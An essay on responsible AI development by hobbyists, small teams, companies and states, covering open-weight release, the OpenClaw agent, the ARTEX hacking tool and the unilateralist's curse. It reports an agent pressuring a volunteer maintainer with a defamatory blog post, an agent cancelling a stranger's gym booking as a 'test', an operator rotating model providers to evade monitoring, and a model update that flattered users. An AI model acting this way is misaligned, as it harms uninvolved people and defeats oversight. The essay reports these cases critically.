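# Responsible AI development by individuals, small groups, companies and states

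## What is responsible AI development, and who has to practise it?

Responsible AI development means building artificial intelligence so that its risks stay at levels most people would tolerate, and having adequate evidence that they do. The risks include accidents, deliberate misuse and slower social damage such as job losses. The duty falls on anyone who builds AI, which now includes people working alone at home, small teams, companies that spend billions of dollars a year, and governments. These developers differ enormously in what they can do and in who can stop them. Many also compete, and it is an open question whether competitors who share no rules on safety or speed can still end up with safe AI.

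The definition follows *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were all then at OpenAI. It requires the risk of harm, weighed by its severity, to be tolerable to most people, and the evidence behind the risk estimate to be acceptable. If a developer releases an untested system and nothing goes wrong, the release was still irresponsible on this definition, because even if the risk was low, nobody had grounds for thinking so.

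In practice, this commits a developer to testing safety and security during development and studying a system's likely social effects before release. It also means being willing to delay a release or abandon a project that falls short, because testing isn't enough if the developer would release the system whatever the results.

Both conditions are hard to apply. Nobody has a settled way to find out what most people would tolerate, and at least one developer does not seem to have tried. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's safety framework 0% for how it set its risk tolerance. The assessors found no sign that the company had consulted the public, sought regulators' views on acceptable risk, or compared its approach with the norms of other industries.

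It is harder to say what counts as adequate evidence. In mature safety-critical industries, engineers often have to meet a numerical reliability threshold. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. "Adequate evidence" in AI therefore has to mean something weaker for now, and the definition leaves the public to judge how much weaker.

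### Responsible and effective are different things

AI development is effective when the system does what its developer wanted. Responsible development often helps with that. Conn (2025), in *The Role of “Everyone Else” in the International Effort Toward Responsible AI*, gives the example of armed forces, which need to know that a system will work as intended and to be able to find out why it failed. An unreliable system is useless to them and dangerous to everyone nearby, so testing for reliability makes the system both more effective and safer. Conn concedes that war can push militaries to field weapons too soon. Reliability is also not enough to make development responsible, because a weapon that works perfectly can still kill people it should not.

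Fine-tuning can make a model less reliable while it still looks successful to its developer. Developers first train a model on a vast body of data, which takes weeks or months and tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. Fine-tuning is further training that changes how the model behaves, for a small fraction of the original cost. A hospital supplier might fine-tune a general model on radiological images, for example. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm or empathetic. The warm models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard tests stayed close to those of more reliable models. A company selling a companion app could judge such a model a success because it is friendly and tests well.

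### Four kinds of developer

Money is the most visible difference between the four levels. The hobbyist, at the bottom, builds, modifies or runs AI without an employer or a business behind the work. Fortune (2025) reported on nanochat, a free project by the former OpenAI researcher Andrej Karpathy that lets anyone with a suitable server and about $100 train a small chatbot. The chatbot answers simple questions and writes stories, and Karpathy compared such models to very young children. Willison (2026) recorded that by January 2026, about $73 and three hours were enough to train a model that beat GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a composite of 22 tests. GPT-2 had originally cost about $43,000 to train.

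A small group can do much more than an individual. Arcee, an American team of 30 people, trained a large model in 33 days for about $20 million, according to VentureBeat. The company had raised just under $50 million in total, so it spent about two-fifths of its capital on a single training run. A team in that position has far more to lose by abandoning a project than a hobbyist who has spent $73.

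Frontier companies, which train models at or near the highest capability yet reached, work on a larger scale. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in 2023. States can also fund and commission AI on a large scale, though Conn notes that militaries build many of their systems from civilian and commercial technology.

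Individuals can do more with AI than their training budgets suggest, because some developers publish their models' weights. These are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Once a developer publishes them, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with its R1 model, anyone can download, run and change the model, and nobody can recall the copies. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. So a hobbyist who could never train a leading model can download one with similar cyber capabilities about half a year later and run it on a rented machine.

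A hobbyist can also modify or build on a model that another developer trained, which makes them a downstream developer. This may not take much work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples. Fine-tuning can also undo the original developer's safety training. The hobbyist can then turn the model into an AI agent by connecting it to tools that let it act on a computer or online. Manus, a commercial agent, searches the web, develops software and makes purchases. When an agent like that goes wrong, it may well damage someone else's computer or lose them money.

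| Level | What it can build | Who bears the harm | What it gains from speed | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | A basic chatbot from scratch; far more by fine-tuning an open-weight model | The hobbyist, and anyone the system reaches | Very little | Hosting platforms, and the law after the fact |
| Small group | A large model, for tens of millions of dollars | Users, and people affected by later versions | Survival and funding | Investors, users, hosting platforms, outside researchers |
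| Company | Models at the frontier | Customers and third parties, often abroad | Market share, scarce chips and talent | Customers, staff, courts, regulators |
| State | Military and public systems, often from commercial parts | Its own citizens and those of other states | Economic and strategic position | Voters, courts, other states |

Hobbyists have the least reason to hurry and the fewest people watching them. Companies face more scrutiny and more pressure to hurry, with that pressure coming largely from other companies.

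### Harm to others, and the pull of competition

A harm or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision is an externality. Askell and colleagues mention software that estimates the risk of releasing an accused person before trial. If the software is biased, it harms accused people, who neither chose it nor paid for it. Ordinary market pressure does little about this kind of harm because defendants can't take their money elsewhere, as dissatisfied customers can.

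Competition adds a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain if all held back, but each has a reason not to. Industrial pollution is the standard example. These problems can benefit the public, and Askell and colleagues give the example of price wars, which companies want to avoid but which save shoppers money. They become harmful when competition leads companies to cut protections for outsiders.

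If companies sacrifice safety to get ahead of each other, the result is a race to the bottom. Suppose two companies each plan three months of safety testing. One cuts its testing to two months, expecting to launch first. The other now expects to come second, so it cuts its testing to two months or one. They launch at about the same time, as they would have with full testing, but both products are riskier and both companies would have preferred the original plan.

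This argument assumes that launching first brings a real advantage, which Askell and colleagues admit may not be true in AI. They also ask why drug companies, which also benefit from launching early, have not raced to the bottom. Their most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces make unsafe products expensive for the companies that sell them.

Without those AI-specific or drug-style rules, developers are in unconstrained competition, in which each sets its own speed and safety, subject only to the market and to general law. Two AI companies would be in this position if their country had no AI statute and they had no agreement with each other. Either could still lose customers over a bad product, or lose a negligence suit, but neither would have to test a model before release. Few large companies are in that position in 2026, since the European Union's AI Act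 and California's SB 53 already impose some AI-specific duties, so unconstrained competition is more useful as a baseline for judging rules and agreements. It is not necessarily unsafe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI disasters might unfold, treats competition as a source of pressure on testing and safety margins, but adds that liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems can change the outcome.

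### How the levels act on one another

Developers make these choices as part of a wider society. In *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem*, Hou and Green (2023) consider which human values AI should follow at four levels of society: individuals and families, organisations, nations and the world as a whole. They argue that the values at these levels shape one another, so fixing one level while neglecting the rest will fail.

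The levels influence one another through familiar channels. Individuals influence companies by buying or refusing products, and nations by voting. Nations constrain companies and citizens through law. Treaties and international pressure influence nations, and through them everyone else. Some bodies sit between levels. The European Union, for example, is above its member states and below the global level, and its data-protection law has changed how companies handle data far outside Europe.

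Hou and Green use content moderation on social media as an example. Companies earn advertising money by keeping people on the site, so they promote posts that draw reactions, and users drift into like-minded circles. American law requires companies to remove little beyond criminal material and copyright violations. A company can therefore obey every relevant rule at home while its product does harm abroad, and Hou and Green cite the attacks on minorities in Myanmar. The failure arises between the company and national levels, because the law the company obeys takes no account of people in other countries.

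This scheme is useful for diagnosis, but it is conceptual and has no data behind it, and Hou and Green acknowledge its limits. They call the influence of individuals on nations and global bodies underdeveloped and consider worldwide governance of content moderation infeasible. The organisational level is also very broad, since it groups corporations with universities, churches and local governments. For AI development, it helps to separate a team of 30 from a company spending $10 billion a quarter. The channels also work unevenly, since refusing to buy has no effect on a hobbyist who gives a model away.

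*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that coalitions usually handle AI risks better than individual companies or countries can. It also states that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives and accountability to adopt them. If this is right, much of the present harm from AI comes from developers not using methods that already exist.

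### How far individual commitment goes

In *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States*, Hadley (2022) calls asking developers to behave better "insufficient for scalable change". Developers are not trained as philosophers or sociologists, and their employers reward speed and profit. Most developers have little influence over what is released, and investigators can rarely trace an incident to one person. Hadley also cites an experiment by McNamara and colleagues in which reading the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, made no difference to how students and professionals made 11 software-related decisions.

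Research inside companies supports the same conclusion. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners. More than 120 of them mention that companies often give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development, and start-ups do worse than large firms. Most of the evidence comes from interviews, so it largely reflects employees' opinions of their employers, but it is consistent from 2019 to 2025. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026) cites earlier research showing that some members of development teams are freer to criticise than others.

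Still, the argument proves less than it first appears to. In the early studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, checks for unfair treatment of particular groups typically began with a few motivated employees, sometimes in conversations at the water cooler. Studies from 2023 onwards describe established procedures and dedicated jobs. The review cannot show that these advocates caused the change, since privacy law and company policy also encouraged it, but in many firms they were doing the work before formal procedures existed.

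Conn also objects to the ethics-code result, arguing that merely reading a code may do nothing, but that the bodies behind real codes promote them and teach people how to apply them. Conn, who led two of the standards projects that the essay recommends, offers no measurements to show that this works better. The essay's stronger point is that only developers and users can take responsibility until governments catch up.

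Hadley's reasons also apply mainly to employees. A hobbyist has no manager demanding an earlier launch and no colleagues to share the blame. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, removes its safeguards and connects it to the internet has usually made those decisions alone.

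## What does responsibility ask of a hobbyist?

Hobbyists face few of the checks that restrain companies. Those who give their programs away have no paying customers to lose. Insurers, who might raise a company's premium, and auditors, who might find a fault before launch, rarely look at a weekend project. Suing its author may cost more than the author owns. General law still applies, even where an AI statute exempts private use, but it mostly takes effect after the damage is done. Hobbyists therefore have to rely mostly on their own judgement to prevent harm.

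That judgement depends partly on what the hobbyist wants, and most of the evidence for this is people's own accounts of their motives. Peter Steinberger, the programmer who created the AI agent OpenClaw, wrote on his blog, steipete, that it was a "playground project" and that he had started exploring AI to have fun and inspire people. He had already spent 13 years on a company and did not want to build another. Hobbyists also care about usefulness and reputation. Users of GitHub, a site where developers share code, can give a project a star, and a popular project brings its author attention. People soon asked Steinberger how they could invest.

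Caution doesn't hurt hobbyists with these motives as it can hurt competing companies, but it gains them little, since few people star a project for its access controls. Hobby projects can hurry even without commercial pressure. OpenClaw's developers, who say they are not selling anything, counted 106 releases in 230 days, most of them within a day or two of the one before. They then went nearly seven weeks without a release while they reworked the program, a pause that might have been harder for a company with sales targets.

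### OpenClaw outgrows its author

OpenClaw runs on its owner's computer. The owner connects it to a model, such as Claude or GPT, and to messaging apps such as WhatsApp. It can then read files, run commands, browse the web and send messages. An owner might ask it to watch an inbox for school emails and pass on anything important.

The first saved change to the project's code dates from 25 November 2025, according to Willison (2026). Steinberger released the program as Clawdbot and renamed it in January at Anthropic's request, according to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*. By mid-February it had a third name, OpenClaw.

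The developers gave users some warning in *Security* (2025), a page of the project's documentation that dates largely from 3 December. They called running such an agent on one's own machine "spicy" and said that people who message the owner could try to trick the agent into doing harm. As one lesson learned the hard way, they described how, on the first day, a friendly tester asked the agent to list everything in its owner's home folder and share the result.

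By 15 February, 82 days after the first commit, the project had 196,000 stars and 600 contributors. Many of the new users had not secured their installations. CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, reported that researchers had found more than 40,000 copies open to the public internet that month, and that over 60% of them had flaws that could let an attacker take control. One flaw let any website take over a running copy without the owner clicking on anything. UNU, the United Nations University, gives a much higher count of 135,000 exposed copies for early 2026, and reports that 12% of the add-ons in the project's marketplace contained malicious code.

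A warning in the documentation was not enough. People who skip the documentation run the default settings, so the developer's choice of defaults matters more than the advice about changing them.

Steinberger announced on 15 February that he was joining OpenAI. Mijares Torres (2026), in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promising that OpenClaw would move to a foundation and that OpenAI would continue to support it. Steinberger wrote that he next wanted to build an agent even his mother could use, and that this would take much more thought about safety. According to TechSpot, OpenClaw moved to a non-profit foundation in July. This gave the project an owner that could outlast its creator's interest, although its main sponsor also sells agents.

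In May 2026 OpenClaw's developers still described the program as "both a product and an experiment". They told users that no set-up was perfectly secure and advised them to start with the least access that works. By default, though, the agent could run commands on its owner's machine without asking first. The developers defended this as a deliberate choice for a single owner who trusts the agent.

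Version 2.0 followed at the end of August, with code from 933 contributors and a simpler installation. The default settings now listed in OpenClaw's *Security* limit outsiders' access. On an ordinary computer, the program accepts connections only from that computer. On most chat services, a stranger who messages the agent gets a pairing code, and the agent ignores the message. Group chats need the owner's approval. The defaults restrict the agent's own actions much less. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* confirms that commands still run without prompts and that sandboxing, which confines an agent to a sealed-off part of the machine, is off unless the owner turns it on.

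These defaults protect the agent's owner from strangers much more than they protect other people from the agent. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) notes that the design leaves users responsible for more of the security configuration than vendor-run services do. Easier installation probably brings in more people who don't know how to configure security.

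### The agent that attacked a volunteer

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent with the GitHub account crabby-rathbun offered a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the code because, according to PC Gamer, the project had reserved that task for human contributors. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written, which accused Shambaugh by name of prejudice. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes the post as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code.

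The agent's operator came forward anonymously some days later. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software without human help. The operator denied ordering the post or reading it before publication, and apologised to Shambaugh.

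An anonymous account like this is hard to check, and the operator may have had a larger part in the post than it describes. If so, this was ordinary harassment carried out using an AI agent. Even if the account is true, the operator chose to give an unsupervised agent a public blog and access to strangers, and owed those strangers several things.

The operator could have reviewed the blog post in a few minutes. Holding back anything the agent wrote about a named person would have preserved the experiment in autonomy, since the experiment was about contributing code and the agent could still have submitted code freely. The maintainers had also never agreed to be test subjects.

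The operator ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts so that it could not leak the operator's personal data, but no comparable safeguard protected anyone else. An agent that only needs to submit code does not need a blog, and not giving it one would have prevented this particular harm.

Shambaugh also had nobody to contact. The operator could have put a working address on the agent's profile without revealing a legal name, which seems a fair compromise for someone worried about harassment. Instead the operator made the agent harder to trace. In Shambaugh's account, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, the operator switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. A provider that sees only part of an agent's behaviour is less likely to notice abuse and suspend the account.

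The operator's slowness to correct the post is the hardest part to excuse. The operator kept the agent running for six days after the post appeared and, according to Shambaugh, never explained why. The operator can be forgiven for not anticipating the post, because few people had seen an agent do this before. But once it was public, the operator should have stopped the agent, corrected the post and written to Shambaugh, which would have taken no more than an afternoon.

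A smaller case from August shows the same gap. Willison quotes an OpenClaw agent that was helping its owner with a gym's booking website. The agent found that the site let anyone cancel other people's reservations. As a test, it cancelled the reservation of the person at the top of the waiting list, then told its owner that they had moved up from fourth place to third. The owner had published no software and, as far as anyone knows, was only trying to get into a gym class.

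### How much harm can one person do?

An insulting blog post and a lost place on a waiting list are minor harms. The larger worry is that AI could let one unskilled person do what used to take a trained team. The evidence on this differs a lot between biology and computer crime.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the biological version in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that model the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading AI models of summer 2025, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The participants received training only in laboratory safety.

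The models made no clear difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, against five of the 76 without it. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The people with AI did somewhat better at growing cells (69% succeeded, against 55%) and tended to get further through the steps of each task. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but their 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes a modest hindrance as well as a substantial benefit.

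Hong and colleagues had also planned for more participants to finish, about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group. So few finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate, and models have improved greatly since. On the other hand, the participants had an equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, which a person working alone would have to obtain. The trial is good evidence that chatbots did not turn most novices into competent virologists in mid-2025, but weak evidence about whether they would in late 2026.

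The record on computer crime is more worrying. In July 2026 a developer using the name Autumn-27 released ARTEX, a free tool for penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses. ARTEX connects to outside AI models, and its agents pursue a goal the user types in plain language. According to Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026), the Chinese security company ThreatBook says ARTEX began as a personal project by one of its engineers.

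Criminals were using ARTEX by August. The FBI found that some attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, and that the tool lets people with little technical knowledge run complex attacks (Phillips, 2026, *FBI warns cybercriminals are using AI to hack companies*). Thieves used it to take the personal data of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. The security company CrowdStrike thinks the likely suspect is a 26-year-old in China who combined ARTEX with Anthropic's Claude Code.

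If CrowdStrike is right, one person harmed tens of thousands of people. But this is a single case, the attacker is only a suspect, and groups caused much of the other known damage. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* describes a gang of seven whom South Korean police arrested over attacks on more than 90 organisations, and a Chinese espionage group that targeted more than 200.

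The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has reported a marked rise since September in attacks that use tools of this kind, but its figures don't show how many attackers worked alone. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that the centre, in its annual report, expects hostile states to be behind the likely attacks on British infrastructure. The rise is therefore stronger evidence that attacks have become cheap and easy than that people acting alone now cause most of the harm.

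The centre's explanation of the attacks helps explain the contrast with biology. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, the attackers relied on ordinary weaknesses such as default passwords, leaked credentials and badly configured systems. An agent can look for these on thousands of machines and loses almost nothing when an attempt fails. In the biology trial, the model only gave advice, and the novice still had to do the work by hand and wait days to find out whether the cells had survived. One person can probably do the most harm where the AI can carry out the whole task.

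ARTEX's developer may have affected more people than any single attacker did. The developer denied involvement in the attacks and took the original down on 8 October, but by then other GitHub users had made more than 12,000 copies, and the tool has kept spreading. According to Shivam's *ARTEX explained*, the security company Check Point counted 2,557 systems that had hosted an ARTEX dashboard. In the developer's defence, honest security teams need such tools, and attackers could have turned to similar ones, including Cairn and PentAGI. That reduces the share of the damage that ARTEX added, but hardly to nothing.

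### Do duties grow with reach?

The cases suggest that a hobbyist's responsibility depends on how many people the system can affect, including people who don't use it. A hobbyist generally owes more after publishing something, and most once many people depend on it, but private use can also affect others. The gym agent had only one user and still harmed a stranger. Someone who trains a small chatbot at home and never connects it to anything owes little, because it affects nobody else.

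For private use, the dividing line is whether the system can act on other people. If it can't, the hobbyist owes others almost nothing. If it can send messages, spend money or use websites, its owner should:

- give it only the access that the task needs;
- approve anything that would be hard for someone else to undo, including public statements about named people;
- check regularly what it has done, and be able to stop it quickly;
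- give the people it deals with a way to reach a human.

This is mostly a matter of minutes, which makes it reasonable to expect even from someone with no money or staff.

Publishing a program changes a hobbyist's responsibilities because other people will run it where its author can't see them. The author should choose default settings for users who will never read the documentation, describe known weaknesses honestly, and offer a private way to report new ones. The author should also consider misuse before release because, as with open-weight models, nobody can recall the copies. If the tool is designed to break into computers, the author could first share it with a small group of known testers. ARTEX's developer eventually announced that the project would become closed source, but by then the restriction could have little effect.

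A hobbyist whose program is widely adopted also has a duty to maintain it or find someone who will. The author of an attack tool that has been widely abused may do best to abandon it, because every improvement would also help criminals. But if Steinberger had abandoned OpenClaw in February, a very large number of people would have been left with an agent full of security holes and nobody to fix them. Handing it to a foundation was more responsible than abandoning it, whatever one thinks of its earlier defaults.

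Volunteers can fairly object that this turns a gift into an unpaid job. If publishing a useful program meant years of compulsory maintenance, many people would keep their work to themselves, and libraries like matplotlib depend on people sharing theirs. Authors should therefore be able to end this duty, either by passing the project on or by telling users clearly that support has stopped and what they should do next.

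A hobbyist can't wait for adoption in the same way before choosing safe defaults. OpenClaw gained 196,000 stars in its first 82 days, and criminals began using ARTEX within about a month of its release. A lone developer who puts off safety until a project becomes popular may have only a few weeks to deal with it, while also answering thousands of new users.

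## What changes when a small team or open-source project releases AI?

A small team can divide the work that overwhelms a lone developer. One member can test a model while another answers users, and someone may object before a bad release goes out. Academic groups, start-ups and volunteer collectives have this advantage, but they have little money compared with a frontier company, and many build on strong models they did not train. The newsletter Technically cites an estimate that 70% of developers who make new models from existing ones start with Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

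Teams that build on another developer's model inherit its faults along with its abilities, and they often can't find out where the faults came from. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, surveyed 16 notable open releases and found that none came with a full account of its training data, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware.

### How far open models trail closed ones

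*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched or beat each open model's score on a composite index of tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These gaps grow by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so Kimi's was only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November.

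How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on the skill and the test. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared GLM-5.3, by the Chinese company Zhipu, with closed models on computer attack and defence. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated a lag of four to seven months in this area, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so the longer estimate may be more accurate. Companies may also have stronger unreleased models, which none of these comparisons would count.

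A team that downloads a model may still be unable to run it. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla lists a set-up of 64 or more specialised chips for it. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server was 10 points below the overall leader, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip was 23 points below. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year. A team that can rent a cluster is therefore a few months behind the frontier, and a team with one good graphics card is perhaps a year behind.

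A model can trail the frontier by that much and still be dangerous. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, because it could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. Those organisations used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. By late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, had strong capabilities of the same kind. They work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and gains from such warnings, but the independent estimates of the lag are similar. Epoch AI also found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each, which almost any start-up and most criminals could afford.

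AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to use the best closed systems to fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. A small team that is the first to publish a dangerous capability shortens that time for everyone.

### Nobody can take a release back

Developers can correct most mistakes in a closed model after releasing it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to an earlier version after outsiders found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI could have stopped offering that model, but it could not have withdrawn the copies people had already downloaded.

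A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can also check who its customers are, watch for misuse and suspend accounts. Once the weights are public, no one can monitor or patch every copy, and users can remove the safeguards. Ordinary open-source software has a milder version of this problem. OpenClaw's maintainers, for example, could publish safer default settings but could not make anyone install them.

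People have already done serious harm with open models. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for producing AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The developers of the original models cannot control how people use these modified copies.

Unlike most decisions a team makes, release can't be undone. A team that waits a month loses a month of benefits but can still release afterwards, so uncertainty is a reason to wait, provided the team uses the time to learn something. That reason is much weaker if an equally capable model is already public. A university group that adapts Qwen to summarise court judgments adds very little to what criminals can already do, and shouldn't have to meet the same standard as the first team to publish a model that can plan cyberattacks.

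### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose several teams could each build the same harmful model, and each decides separately whether to release it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that the model may well be released even if every team is careful and wants only the common good, because only one team has to misjudge whether to release it.

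Suppose N teams each have a probability p of wrongly judging the release safe, and their errors are independent. The chance that they all hold back is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one releases is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at 5%, that is about 23% for five teams and 64% for 20. The risk grows with the number of teams, even if each is as careful as before.

When any one of several teams can release an AI system, the most optimistic team makes the decision for everyone. As a group grows, the average of its members' independent judgements tends to become more accurate, but the highest judgement tends to move further above the truth. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, reportedly believing that they "could do little harm". Many others could have introduced rabbits but had not. Austin's rabbits multiplied and destroyed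 large areas of farmland.

One of the three remedies Bostrom and colleagues suggest is for the teams to share their data and reasoning before anyone acts. This may settle the disagreement, but sharing can also spread dangerous knowledge.

A team that cannot talk to the others can correct for the curse by itself. Its decision to release only matters if everyone else has held back, so it should ask what it would believe if it knew it was the most optimistic team. Bostrom and colleagues work through a case in which the true value of an action varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and each team's estimate has a random error with the same standard deviation. A team on its own should act if its estimate is above zero. With two teams, each should require an estimate above 0.54, and with four, above 1. Few teams could put a number on the value of a release, but they can easily apply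 the lesson and demand more evidence when many others could do the same thing.

The last remedy is for teams to defer to a law, a custom or a majority vote, even when they privately disagree. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They resumed after agreeing on safety guidelines at a conference the following year.

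However, AI teams may not make their errors independently, because they read the same papers, run the same tests and often start from the same model. If they always made the same mistakes, 20 teams would be no more likely than one to make a harmful release, and the risk would stay at 5%. Their errors are probably partly shared. The table shows the chance of a harmful release if each team is wrong 5% of the time, first with independent errors and then with all the teams sharing a single judgement half the time.

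| Rule and type of error | 5 teams | 20 teams |
|---|---|---|
| Any team can release; independent errors | 23% | 64% |
| Any team can release; shared judgement half the time | 14% | 35% |
| A majority must agree; independent errors | 0.1% | Almost 0 |
| A majority must agree; shared judgement half the time | 2.6% | 2.5% |

Shared errors make the curse milder, but they also make voting less effective, because voting can't correct a mistake that everyone makes. A team worried about this would learn more from one reviewer who uses different tests than from ten who use the team's own tests.

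The same arithmetic applies to vetoes, which can block a good release. If each of five maintainers has a veto, and each wrongly judges a beneficial release harmful 5% of the time, they will block about 23% of beneficial releases. Bostrom and colleagues compare this with the United Nations Security Council, where any of five permanent members can stop a resolution. A mistaken veto is easier to repair than a mistaken release, since the maintainers can vote again later. But if every member has a copy of the weights, a frustrated member can get around a veto by publishing them alone. A volunteer collective would do better to limit who holds the weights before release, and then decide by majority after giving members time to object.

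Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the group has drawbacks too. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember lone dissenters' successes better than their failures, and that a wider electorate might have supported Ellsberg. The choice of voters also matters for AI, because the teams able to release a model are mostly people who wanted to build it, and the people it might harm usually have no vote.

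### What release norms can achieve

In a staged release, a team first gives a limited group access to the model, watches what they do with it, and then decides whether to publish the weights. This lets the team learn from real users while it can still withdraw the model. But a staged release can't show what people will do once they have their own copies, and running the model for others costs money that a volunteer group may not have. Casper and colleagues still list staged release among the field's open technical problems.

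Testing before release has to be tougher for an open model than for a closed one, because attackers will modify the version that the team tested. The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), recommends testing for worst-case misuse, including retraining the model to cause harm. This is expensive, but a small team can reduce the cost by focusing on what its own changes added. If the original developer has published good test results, the team mainly needs to know whether its version can do anything more harmful than the original.

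Many small teams can't use the safeguard with the best evidence, which is filtering dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. A team that downloads a finished model can't filter its original training data and can only choose a model whose developer did. Casper and colleagues describe experiments in which filtering substantially reduced models' knowledge of topics relevant to biological weapons, and one method used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. Another attempt, on gpt-oss, was ineffective, however. Filtering also works poorly for simple behaviour such as offensive language, and it may not suit hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

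Documentation would help with that choice, but it is often incomplete. Casper and colleagues note that developers often don't publish how much data they filtered or how much computing power they used to do it, so outsiders can't easily tell why filtering worked in one model and failed in another. Good documentation helps honest teams avoid mistakes, but it doesn't stop someone who wants to cause harm.

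Licences that forbid certain uses have a similar limit. A hospital or an established company will probably obey them because it has lawyers and a reputation to protect, but an anonymous criminal won't, and the team that wrote the licence may be unable to find the criminal or afford a lawsuit. There is little published evidence on how much misuse such licences prevent. They may still be worth having because they give a hosting platform clear grounds for removing a harmful version.

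Platforms can make a model much harder to obtain by taking it down, but they can't delete the copies people already have, so speed matters a great deal. Qwen models had 153.6 million downloads in February 2026 alone, according to Technically. As with licences, we lack good measurements of how much harm moderation prevents. Government review adds little so far. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* says the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risk reportedly leaves out open models.

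A small team can't rely on any one of these norms, but it can combine the ones that need fewer resources. It can start from a well-documented model, test what it has changed, and give a few outsiders access before publishing. It may also have legal duties if it modifies a model heavily.

### Would restricting open models make AI safer?

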